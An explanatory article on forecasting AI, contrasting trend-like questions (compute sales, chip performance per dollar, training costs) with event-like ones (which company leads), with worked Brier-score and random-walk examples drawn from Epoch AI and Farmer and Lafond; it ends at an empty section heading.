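# Trend-like and event-like questions in AI forecasting

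## What is the difference between a trend-like and an event-like question about AI?

AI forecasting is the attempt to put numbers on the future of artificial intelligence: how capable it will become, how many people will use it, who will build it and what effects it will have. Governments, companies and researchers use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. The past is a far better guide to some of these questions than to others. Two examples from late 2026 make the difference plain:

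- How much AI computing power will chipmakers sell next year?
- Which company will have the best AI model?

A forecaster answering the question about computing power ("compute") can start from past growth. According to the research group Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Some of next year's demand for chips can also be seen in data centres already under construction, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI reasoned this way when it inferred another year of roughly fourfold growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity from outside forecasts of the electrical capacity the two companies would have by the end of 2026. The natural answer to the compute question is therefore a range. A forecaster might say that sales will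 be between two and three times this year's, with 2.5 as the middle. If the result were 2.2, that forecast would be slightly off but still useful.

The question about the best model has no such middle, because nothing lies halfway between Google and Anthropic. A forecaster can only give odds. In *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, the Taipei reporter 吳 (2026) gave the odds on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, for which company would have the best model at the end of October 2026. With less than three weeks to go, traders had Google at 70%, Anthropic at 23%, Meta at 3.5% and OpenAI below 1%. Even these odds depend on a convention for what counts as "best". Under the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the best model is the one ranked first on a public leaderboard, and if two companies are still tied after every other test, the one earlier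 in the alphabet wins.

A trend-like question is about the level or growth of a quantity whose past values are a useful guide to its next ones. The level is the value at a given time, such as the computing power sold in one quarter, and growth is the rate at which the level changes. The simplest way to answer a trend-like question is extrapolation, which means continuing the past rate of change. An event-like question is about whether or when a particular thing will happen, or who will do it, and past data are little help in predicting that single case.

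Both definitions depend on how useful the past is for forecasting, and the past can be a poor guide even when there is a number to track. In 2023, quarterly additions of computing capacity were growing about sixfold a year. Extrapolating that rate over the next two years would have predicted a 36-fold rise, but the actual rise was about sixfold. Epoch AI also reports signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull between generations of chips.

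*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "judgemental" questions, such as whether a certain person will be president of a certain country, and time-series questions about prices and other recorded quantities. To score both in the same way, the paper turns the time series into threshold questions, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a measured quantity passes a stated value by a stated date. Each question asks for P(Y(r) > v | data up to day d), the probability that the quantity Y will exceed the value v on date r, given what is known on day d.

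Threshold questions, which are common on betting sites, can make a predictable quantity look unpredictable. Suppose a forecaster expects chip sales to grow between two and three times. The forecaster can be almost certain that sales will grow by at least half, but with the same knowledge can give only about even odds that they will grow by more than 2.5 times. A similar effect may explain why every language model tested in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) forecast politics better than economics and finance. The paper suggests this could be because the economic questions often split a single figure, such as inflation, into narrow bands. It also suggests that language models are weak with numbers, in which case the finding may not apply to people.

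### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

When a data series doesn't help, a forecaster can use the base rate, which is how often events of the given kind have happened in comparable cases or periods. The difficulty is choosing what counts as comparable. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of someone about to found a start-up, who could look at the success rate of all start-ups, of all new businesses, or of those founded by friends, and would get a different number each time. The race between AI companies has a short history and few entrants, so its base rates rest on little data.

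Judging odds takes many forecasts. If Polymarket's traders give Google a 70% chance of winning and it loses, that doesn't show they were wrong, since a 70% chance fails three times in ten. But we can check whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance actually happen. Good forecasting requires calibration, but calibration isn't enough. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that anybody can be perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin.

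The Brier score rewards both calibration and being confidently right. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) defines it as the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For example, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a contract on the exchange Kalshi about which company's model will top the coding table of the LiveBench benchmark on 31 December 2026. In late August, traders put Anthropic's chance near 60%, while a panel of eight experts put it at 35% and had OpenAI marginally ahead. If Anthropic wins, the traders' score is (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 and the panel's is (1 − 0.35)² = 0.42. If Anthropic loses, the traders score 0.36 and the panel 0.12. One result will not show which group understood the race better.

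A raw Brier score also mixes skill with the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a forecaster says 5% every time about events that happen 5% of the time. The average score will be about 0.05, five times better than the coin-tosser's, without any insight into individual cases. Open Philanthropy therefore warns against comparing people who forecast different things, since those who work on sport or weather may score better than those who work on rare disasters simply because their subject is easier. A fair test measures how much a forecaster improves on a simple rule applied to the same questions, such as the base rate or a straight-line extrapolation. Any claim that people forecast trends better than events has to pass this kind of test.

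Rare events cause a further problem, which Sempere illustrates with a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% each year has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. If one catastrophe happens in fifty years, the squared errors add up to 0.98 for the forecaster who said 2% and 1.00 for the one who said 0%, so the correct forecaster ends up only slightly ahead.

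### Why a sum is easier to forecast than a single case

Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin with better than even odds. In a thousand tosses, however, the number of heads will fall between roughly 470 and 530 about 95% of the time. The individual tosses are no more predictable, but they are independent, so surprises in one direction mostly offset surprises in the other, and the total mainly reflects the even odds that all the tosses share.

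The same cancelling happens in total sales of AI compute. One company's data centre opens three months late while another's opens early, and one buyer trims an order while another enlarges it. As long as these accidents have separate causes, they barely change the total. The total depends more on forces that affect every buyer at once, such as the demand for AI services and the falling price of computation, and those tend to change more slowly.

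With a single case, there are no other cases to offset it. In August 2026, 商傳媒 reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the LiveBench coding table with 85.99 points and OpenAI's best model had 83.94, so one new release could have reversed the order. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on 9 June, had to suspend it three days later because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. A government order like that can decide who leads on a given day. It matters much less to a forecast of the table's highest score, whoever holds it, because a rival was only two points behind.

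The causes cancel out only if they are independent and none is large enough to dominate the sum. A war that closed the main chip factories would affect every buyer at once, so adding more buyers to the sum would not cancel out its effect.

The same logic applies to forecasters. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that if people have roughly the same information and make random mistakes in turning it into probabilities, a simple average of their forecasts removes much of the error. Averaging does not remove the error caused by a wrong assumption they all share.

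### Sceptics and meliorists

Scholars of world politics have long disagreed about how far ahead anyone can forecast. Tetlock and colleagues think it far-fetched to predict who will be president of the United States in 25 years. They think it less far-fetched to forecast "slow-motion variables" over the same span, such as national borders, the spread of nuclear weapons, or the ranking of countries by wealth and life expectancy. They compare this to the work of structural engineers, who cannot predict the day a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations.

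Two schools of thought disagree about long-range forecasting. Radical sceptics hold that it soon becomes hopeless, because small accidents compound and history is path-dependent. Moderate meliorists agree that accuracy falls with time, but expect it to fall more slowly for some subjects than others, so that some long-range forecasts remain useful. They concede that outside shocks can defeat the best forecasters and that experts are prone to fads. When the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, the results varied by subject, as meliorists would expect, though the study was small.

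The questions that Tetlock and colleagues scored were event-like in form, such as whether a given country would declare itself a nuclear power or whether its borders would change. These changes were candidates for forecasting because they have known precursors and are rare but not vanishingly so (the researchers required a rate between 5% and 25% over 25 years). An event with a stable base rate and visible warning signs may therefore be easier to forecast than a quantity that is changing abruptly, so the wording of a question about AI is an unreliable sign of whether it is trend-like or event-like.

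### Three views of the split

One view is that the split between trend-like and event-like questions is real and should guide planning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, comes close to this view, though it supports it less strongly than it appears to. The review grades the signals that people use to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Trends in compute and capital investment get a high grade for robustness, and predictions of a specific arrival date get a low one. The grades reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, and the review states that they do not measure accuracy in predicting dates. It also notes that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability, and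 that extrapolation cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau.

Another view is that the difference is one of degree. Tetlock and colleagues observe that most things people care about blend regular processes with chance, and that the blend shifts with the time span. Compute, for example, may be a trend over one year and an open question over ten. How a quantity is measured also matters. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast milestones in AI capability, which failed because the public record would not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. The paper argues that calculating when a curve will cross a threshold means little if the points on the curve are not comparable. If this view is right, the two categories are a convenience, and the main task is to estimate how far each series can be trusted and for how long.

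The most pessimistic view is that the split fails for AI in particular, because even the aggregates are fragile. One reason is that they depend on so few actors. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. With so few buyers, a change of plans at one company can move the total. The other reason is feedback. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that technological progress becomes very hard to forecast reliably once AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Forecasts also affect what they describe, since optimistic ones attract money and talent. But feedback can also sustain a trend. Sarma and colleagues recall that Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a planning target for the whole semiconductor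 industry, and the planning helped to keep the trend going.

These views lead to different testable predictions. If trend-like and event-like questions differ in kind, forecasters should beat simple rules by more, or at least make smaller errors, on aggregates than on single events. If they differ only in degree, accuracy should decline gradually as the time span grows and the data get worse, with no clear gap between the two types. If AI is a special case, its aggregates should depart from their past trends more often than comparable series in other fields.

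Whether a question is trend-like or event-like affects what people can schedule when they plan safety work. A government that trusts the compute trend can decide now how many evaluators and how much hardware it will need to test models two years from now. If it cannot know which company will build those models, it should avoid testing methods that work with only one company's systems. If the compute trend is fragile, the timetable should allow for models arriving earlier or later than expected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts how experts in 2021 badly underestimated progress on two well-known benchmarks, and argues that such errors leave safety researchers perpetually catching up. Those benchmark scores were measured quantities, which is a reason not to assume that anything that can be graphed is safe to extrapolate.

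Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners prepare for a range of futures and decide in advance which observations would make them change course, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. Sempere makes the related complaint that AI forecasting questions rarely bear on a decision anyone is about to make. Tournament organisers have asked how many papers on language processing will appear by 2030, but a funder might benefit more from a forecast of whether a particular line of safety research will succeed. This second question is event-like, has few good precedents, and is much harder to answer.

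## How can one tell which kind a given question is?

A forecaster cannot classify a question as trend-like or event-like if it has no definite answer. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can score without knowing how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. It also cites a 1977 prediction that anyone can check, that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. "Will hospitals rely on AI by 2030?" is also too vague to score until someone specifies which hospitals and how much use.

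Once a question is precise, its predictability depends on what produces the answer. *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, lists three conditions: forecasters understand the causes, they have plenty of data, and their forecasts do not change the outcome. Electricity demand usually meets all three. It depends mostly on temperature, with smaller effects from holidays and the economy. Exchange rates meet only the condition about data, and guesses about whether a rate will rise or fall tomorrow are right about half the time, so plenty of data is not enough. For AI, it helps to divide these conditions more finely and add some about how the quantity is produced, which gives six criteria.

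### Six criteria

A trend-like question needs a long record, measured the same way throughout. Epoch AI tracks the performance per dollar of AI chips with the same formula every quarter, dividing the combined computing performance of the chips sold by what buyers spent on them. But the series is short, covering only the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025. The price of using AI is harder to extrapolate because it depends on what the AI has to do, so a forecaster must first choose which rate of decline to use. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models, the most capable of their time, on tests of abilities such as knowledge,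 reasoning and mathematics.

The answer to a trend-like question should also be a sum of the actions of many people or organisations that decide independently, such as the number of people who use AI chatbots. The size of the largest training run doesn't meet this condition, because one company decides it.

Inertia also makes a quantity easier to forecast, because factories, long contracts and equipment already in use keep next year's figure close to what this year's would suggest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that two components limited the production of AI chips in 2025: high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Manufacturers cannot expand such capacity quickly, so a forecaster who knows the capacity can put a ceiling on chip production for the next few quarters. By contrast, a company can decide in an afternoon whether to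 let the public download its best model.

The stock of chips in use has more inertia than annual sales, but less than one might expect. Suppose chips now in use provide 100 units of computing power and forecasters expect next year's sales to add 150. If sales fall 20% short, the year-end total is 220 instead of 250, or 12% below the forecast. The same shortfall in sales would barely change the total for a slow-growing stock, such as the world's cars.

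A trend is more likely to continue if a known mechanism drives it. For AI chips, part of the known mechanism is that each generation's performance has risen faster than its price. Nobody has a comparable account of when researchers will find a replacement for today's training methods. But knowing a mechanism may improve forecasts less than one would hope. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's law, under which the cost of a product falls by a constant fraction each time its cumulative production doubles, on 51 products. Wright's law forecast costs about as well as continuing the past rate of decline, because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate, and then the two methods give the same forecast. It did no better even though the test supplied the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster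 would not have.

The mechanism matters more when somebody intervenes. If an export ban halved the growth of chip production, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall more slowly, while a simple time trend would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate. Wright's law has the advantage here only if production causes the fall in costs. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that causation may run the other way, since lower prices raise sales, and they cite work that found costs falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

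Forecasts can also change the outcome. When traders believe that a currency will rise, they pay more for it at once, so the price already reflects the forecast. A chipmaker's share price responds in the same way, but the number of chips it ships next quarter depends mostly on its factories. A credible forecast of an AI-assisted cyberattack may have the opposite effect, leading companies to strengthen their defences so that the attack fails or never happens.

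The last criterion is that the answer is a level, such as a number of chips, rather than a name or a date. This criterion is the easiest to check but also the weakest, because trends sometimes determine names and dates quite well.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to calculate how far a trend can be trusted. They studied the unit costs of technologies, which tend to change by a percentage each year and not by a fixed amount. They therefore worked with the logarithm of cost, in which equal steps are equal percentage changes. Their basic model is:

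y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in y and is negative when costs fall. The random shock n(t) has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

The more familiar method is to draw a straight line through the logarithms, which assumes that the year after a bad one returns to the line. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the effects of shocks accumulate. *Seeing into the Future* compares the two methods on forecasts of economic output from 1990 to 2030. Their middle forecasts are close, but the random walk's forecast is much more uncertain. If AI progress behaves like a random walk, anyone who fits a line to a chart of it and judges the uncertainty from the scatter around that line will be overconfident.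 Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes today's value and adds τ times the estimated drift. Two errors enter:

- **Future shocks.** Each year brings a new shock with variance K². The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to τK².
- **Error in the drift.** An average of m past changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The result is τ²K²/m.

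Together they give the variance of the forecast error:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when τ = m. When the forecast horizon is shorter than the record, new shocks are the larger source of error. Beyond that, uncertainty about the true growth rate contributes more.

More data improve the estimate of a quantity's drift only if they cover more years. The average of the past changes equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between have no effect on it. Measuring the quantity monthly instead of yearly therefore improves the estimate of its volatility but not of its drift.

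### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date for years whose results are already known. They began with cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. At each possible starting date, they used the latest five yearly changes to forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in total. They divided each error by the volatility estimated at the time so that they could pool the results for different technologies, such as milk and transistors.

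The errors grew with the forecast period as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond allowed a fraction θ of each year's shock to recur the next year. A value of θ = 0.63 matched the errors well across all forecast periods, but they got that value by fitting it to those errors. Direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. Some of the excess error may therefore have another source, though such short series give poor estimates of θ.

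One candidate is a structural break, a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series beyond its usual noise. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks, but their data contain several clear cases. A forecast made before a break for a date after it will usually miss, which adds to the measured error. The error ranges they fitted to these results therefore account for breaks of the size and frequency found in those 53 histories, but not for a kind of break that none of those technologies went through.

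Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. If growth rates had been shifting all the time, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

The results look somewhat better than they should because of how the technologies were selected. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it had improved, including the years they then forecast, so they were more likely to exclude a technology whose progress stalled. Nuclear power, whose costs rose, was among the 13 they excluded. It is also a reason to be wary of relying on experts instead, because for several decades they underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

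The sample is also an imperfect match for AI. Of the 53 technologies, 39 were chemicals or metals and only four were hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. The model does not include causes, so news that a factory has burned down would not change its forecasts. It also does not account for changes in quality, though a television today does far more than an old one. The test did not cover quantities produced, and Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart from steady exponential growth. This matters for AI because many of its best-known trends are in amounts of computing power, not prices.

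### How the threshold changes the difficulty

We can use the formula to calculate how much the choice of threshold matters. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year. Performance per dollar is the inverse of cost per unit of performance, so the model applies with the sign of the drift reversed. The drift is the natural logarithm of 1.49, about 0.40. Suppose K is 0.15 and the forecaster has data on ten past yearly changes.

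Two years ahead, the middle forecast is 1.49² = 2.22 times today's level, which has a natural logarithm of 0.80. The variance of the error in the logarithm is 0.15² × (2 + 4/10) = 0.054, so the standard deviation is about 0.23. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41, which is 1.7 standard deviations below the middle forecast, so the chance of reaching at least 1.5 times today's level is about 95%. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is only 0.45 standard deviations below, so the chance of at least doubling is about 67%. The chance of at least tripling is about 10%.

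If the model is right, a forecaster who gave these odds would expect a Brier score of 0.04 on the 1.5-times question and 0.22 on the doubling question. The second score is barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Tournament organisers still have a good reason to choose thresholds close to the expected value, because they learn little from a question with an obvious answer.

A volatility of 0.15 is probably too low for AI chips. Farmer and Lafond estimated that figure for solar panels, whose cost fell by only about 10% a year. They found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, and the relationship in their data implies a volatility of about 0.3 for a drift of 0.40. Epoch AI's short series gives a similar estimate of 0.31, based on just two annual changes in average performance per dollar, a 23% rise in 2024 and a 91% rise in 2025. Raising the volatility to 0.3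 lowers the chance of a 1.5-fold improvement within two years from 95% to 80%, and the chance of doubling from 67% to 59%. If shocks also carry over at the rate that matched Farmer and Lafond's errors, the chances fall to 76% and 57%.

### How the horizon changes the difficulty

The further ahead the forecaster looks, the wider the range of plausible levels. With the same growth rate and ten past changes, the simple formula gives these ranges for chip performance per dollar, as multiples of today's level:

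| Years ahead | Middle forecast | 90% range if K = 0.15 | 90% range if K = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.3 | 1.0 to 4.8 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 3.7 to 14 | 1.9 to 28 |
| 10 | 54 | 18 to 163 | 6 to 490 |

A buyer planning for next year can work with any of the one-year ranges. Over ten years, at the higher volatility, the top of the range is about 80 times the bottom. Someone planning a data centre would learn little from that range except that chips will probably be much better. The real uncertainty is even greater, because the forecaster does not have ten years of consistent data.

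A question with a fixed threshold is different because it can become easier again at longer horizons. With K at 0.15, the chance that performance per dollar will have at least doubled is about 3% after one year, 67% after two and 96% after three. The answer is almost certainly no at one year, uncertain at two and almost certainly yes at three. The date of the doubling is therefore fairly predictable, so "when will the line be crossed?" can be a trend-like question if growth is fast compared with its volatility.

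Even a question about who or what will come first can be trend-like. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose price has no tendency to rise or fall. With solar costs falling about 10% a year, the chance that solar is cheaper passes 50% after about 11 years, however volatile the competitor's price is. The difference between the two trends largely determines which is cheaper. Among AI companies, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would catch up in about two years and five months if it started with half its rival's spending. If both grew at the same rate from the same level, only shocks would decide who was ahead.

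### Sorting eleven questions about AI

Some questions clearly meet some of the criteria and fail others. Anthropic's spending on computing power next year is a level, and long contracts give it some inertia, but it depends on a single company's plans. Nvidia's share price has a long, exact record and thousands of traders, but whether it rises or falls tomorrow is close to a coin toss because the price already reflects what those traders expect.

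The number of AI laws that American states pass in a year is especially hard to classify. Fifty legislatures vote separately, which should steady the total, but they copy one another's bills and react to the same scandals, and Congress could override many of their laws with a single act. The total also depends on whether a budget that funds an AI office counts as an AI law. A forecaster could reasonably extrapolate the total one year ahead, with a wide range, but would have little basis for a forecast five years ahead.

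The ratings below are judgements, since no formula combines the criteria into a score. Failing one criterion can outweigh meeting several others, as with the share price. A rating of "between" means that extrapolation is a sensible starting point, but one decision or shock could easily overturn it.

| Question | Long, consistent record | Many independent contributors | Inertia | Known mechanism | Little reaction to forecasts | Answer is a level | Kind |
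|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI computing power will chipmakers sell next year? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Trend-like |
| How many people will use AI chatbots next year? | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Trend-like |
| What will AI chip performance per dollar be in two years? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trend-like |
| What will it be in ten years? | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Between |
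| How much will Anthropic spend on computing power next year? | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Between |
| How large will the largest training run be next year? | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Between |
| How many AI laws will American states pass next year? | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Between |
| Will Nvidia's share price rise tomorrow? | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Event-like |
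| Which company will lead a public ranking of AI models in a year? | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | Event-like |
| When will a new method replace today's way of training AI? | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Event-like |
| Will a war stop chip production in Taiwan next year? | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Event-like |

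## How steady are the trends in compute, chip prices and training costs?

In November 2026, Epoch AI put these growth rates on the main inputs to AI development:

- The compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020.
- The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023.
- Chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023.
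- The cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year.

All four quantities are clearly rising, but their rates are less certain because companies disclose little and Epoch AI has to estimate most of the figures. It estimates chip sales by working backwards from revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and converts the result into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The growth figure for training compute covers the five largest language models at any time, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The largest training run in that record, for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Data on closed frontier models have been scarce since early 2025, so the training trend is based mostly on older models.

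Epoch AI calculates a model's training cost by spreading the price of the computing cluster over the cluster's working life and counting only the share that covers the training time. By this method, Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train.

The rates also depend on one another. If developers use five times as much compute each year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much, their costs must grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year, close to the published 3.5. Any error in the training compute estimate therefore carries over into the cost estimate.

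### The parts of compute growth

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated that, among the ten largest models at any time since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of chips by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips accounted for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. In a sample of 22 models, the fraction of top speed achieved rose by only about 10% a year.

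Longer training runs cannot supply a third of the growth indefinitely, because a competitor that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile for this reason. Run lengths have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and at that rate developers would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. They may already have stopped lengthening their runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months.

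Suppose total training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and chips keep getting 1.41 times faster. While training runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, developers need about 2.5 times as many chips as the year before. Once runs stop lengthening, developers need about 3.5 times as many. Total compute would follow the same trend before and after the change, but sustaining it would take far more chips and electricity.

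### Why chip performance per dollar rises in steps

From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, chip performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year. Most spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200, and Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell only from $30,000 to $28,000 between 2023 and 2024. Then Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, whose first widely sold version offered nearly twice the performance per dollar. Blackwell chips made up about 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 60% by the second quarter of 2025, and average performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year.

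In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, performance per dollar rose by about 13% between the second quarters of 2023 and 2024, and by about 101% over the following year. A forecaster who expected 49% each year would have been far too high and then far too low. Over the two years together, the forecast would have been a 2.22-fold rise, close to the actual 2.27-fold rise. That match makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the 49% comes from a line fitted to the same data.

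A forecast for the coming year should start from the chipmakers' release schedule. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, by October 2026, but according to Epoch AI it had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Performance per dollar could therefore grow faster than the trend in 2027 if Rubin improves on Blackwell as much as Blackwell did on the H100.

This stepwise growth also differs from the random walk in Farmer and Lafond's model, where a bad year doesn't help predict the next one. With chip generations, a flat year makes a jump more likely, so one-year errors partly cancel. But the series includes only one full changeover between generations, which isn't enough to measure how much the errors cancel.

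Chip sales jump for similar reasons. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, because more of them were a newer, faster type.

### How much the estimates have changed

The table compares Epoch AI's rates from November 2026 with its earlier estimates of the same trends. The earlier cost estimate comes from Cottier and colleagues (2024), a study led by Epoch AI staff. The last column shows how far apart forecasts based on the two rates would be after three years.

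| Yearly growth factor | Earlier estimate | Its 90% interval | November 2026 | Ratio after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Computing power of chips sold | 3.3 | 2.7 to 4.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.35 | 1.25 to 1.47 | 1.49 | 1.3 |
| Training cost | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Three of the four new figures fall outside the earlier 90% intervals. Those intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting a line to a given set of data, and analysts may later choose a different period or way of measuring, so the intervals were not necessarily wrong.

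The change in the chip sales figure came mostly from the choice of period. The early 2026 estimate of 3.3 covered sales since 2022. If sales grow sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, average growth is about 3.3-fold a year, even though sales don't grow at that rate in any of the three years. As late as May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) used a rate of 3.4 to project the world's capacity to run AI models as far ahead as 2032. Using 2.5 instead would reduce the projected growth over six years to about a sixth as much.

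The method for measuring performance per dollar also changed. According to Epoch AI, the older method compared leading chips at their launch prices and included a share of the server cost. The new one averages over all the chips bought in each quarter and leaves out the server cost. Both measures are reasonable, but someone budgeting for a data centre has to pay for the servers too.

The revision to cost is the largest and the hardest to explain. Cottier and colleagues measured growth from 2016, when many notable models still cost only thousands of dollars to train. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models suggest a rate between the old figure of 2.4 and the new one of 3.5. From GPT-3 in 2020, at $2 million, to Grok 4 in 2025, at $500 million, cost grew by a factor of about 2.9 a year. If cost keeps growing from Grok 4's level by a factor of 2.4 a year, a training run will cost about $40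 billion by mid-2030. At 3.5 a year, it will cost about $260 billion.

The trend in training compute has held up best, even though it depends on the decisions of a handful of companies. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended expecting compute to grow by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Starting from Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, that rate would put the largest model at 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4 was within that range, at about 5 × 10²⁶. This is a fairer test than most because Epoch published the rate before the result was known, but it is a single success, and some companies may have done larger runs in secret.

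Forecasting training compute would have been harder in 2020. Using only data from before GPT-3's release that year, Epoch AI found that training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year among all notable models and 6.9 among the largest. Extending those rates to the end of 2023 gives a range of about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Gemini Ultra was within that range, but the upper end was 15 times the lower end. Growth among the largest models had also slowed around 2018, to a factor of about 4.2 a year. That estimate leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing programs that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the rate after 2018 to 3.3.

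### The case for growth to 2030

In its 2030 report, Epoch AI assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop, and concludes that there is none before 2030. If growth does continue, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 200 times as much as Grok 4 used. It would need a cluster costing about $200 billion and drawing around 10 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of leading clusters, projects a similar power draw of 9 gigawatts.

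The report also supports its extrapolation with evidence on spending and revenue. Developers and chipmakers had already made spending plans consistent with the trend until 2028. Leading AI companies' revenues were growing about threefold a year, a rate that would take them to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Construction has kept pace since then. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had found that the performance of leading clusters doubled every nine months.

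However, part of the argument is circular, because investors will pay for more compute if AI becomes more useful, and AI is expected to become more useful through that extra compute. Epoch AI accepts that investment is the largest uncertainty. It lists tighter regulation, a change in investors' mood, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend might not hold.

### Power, chips, data and money

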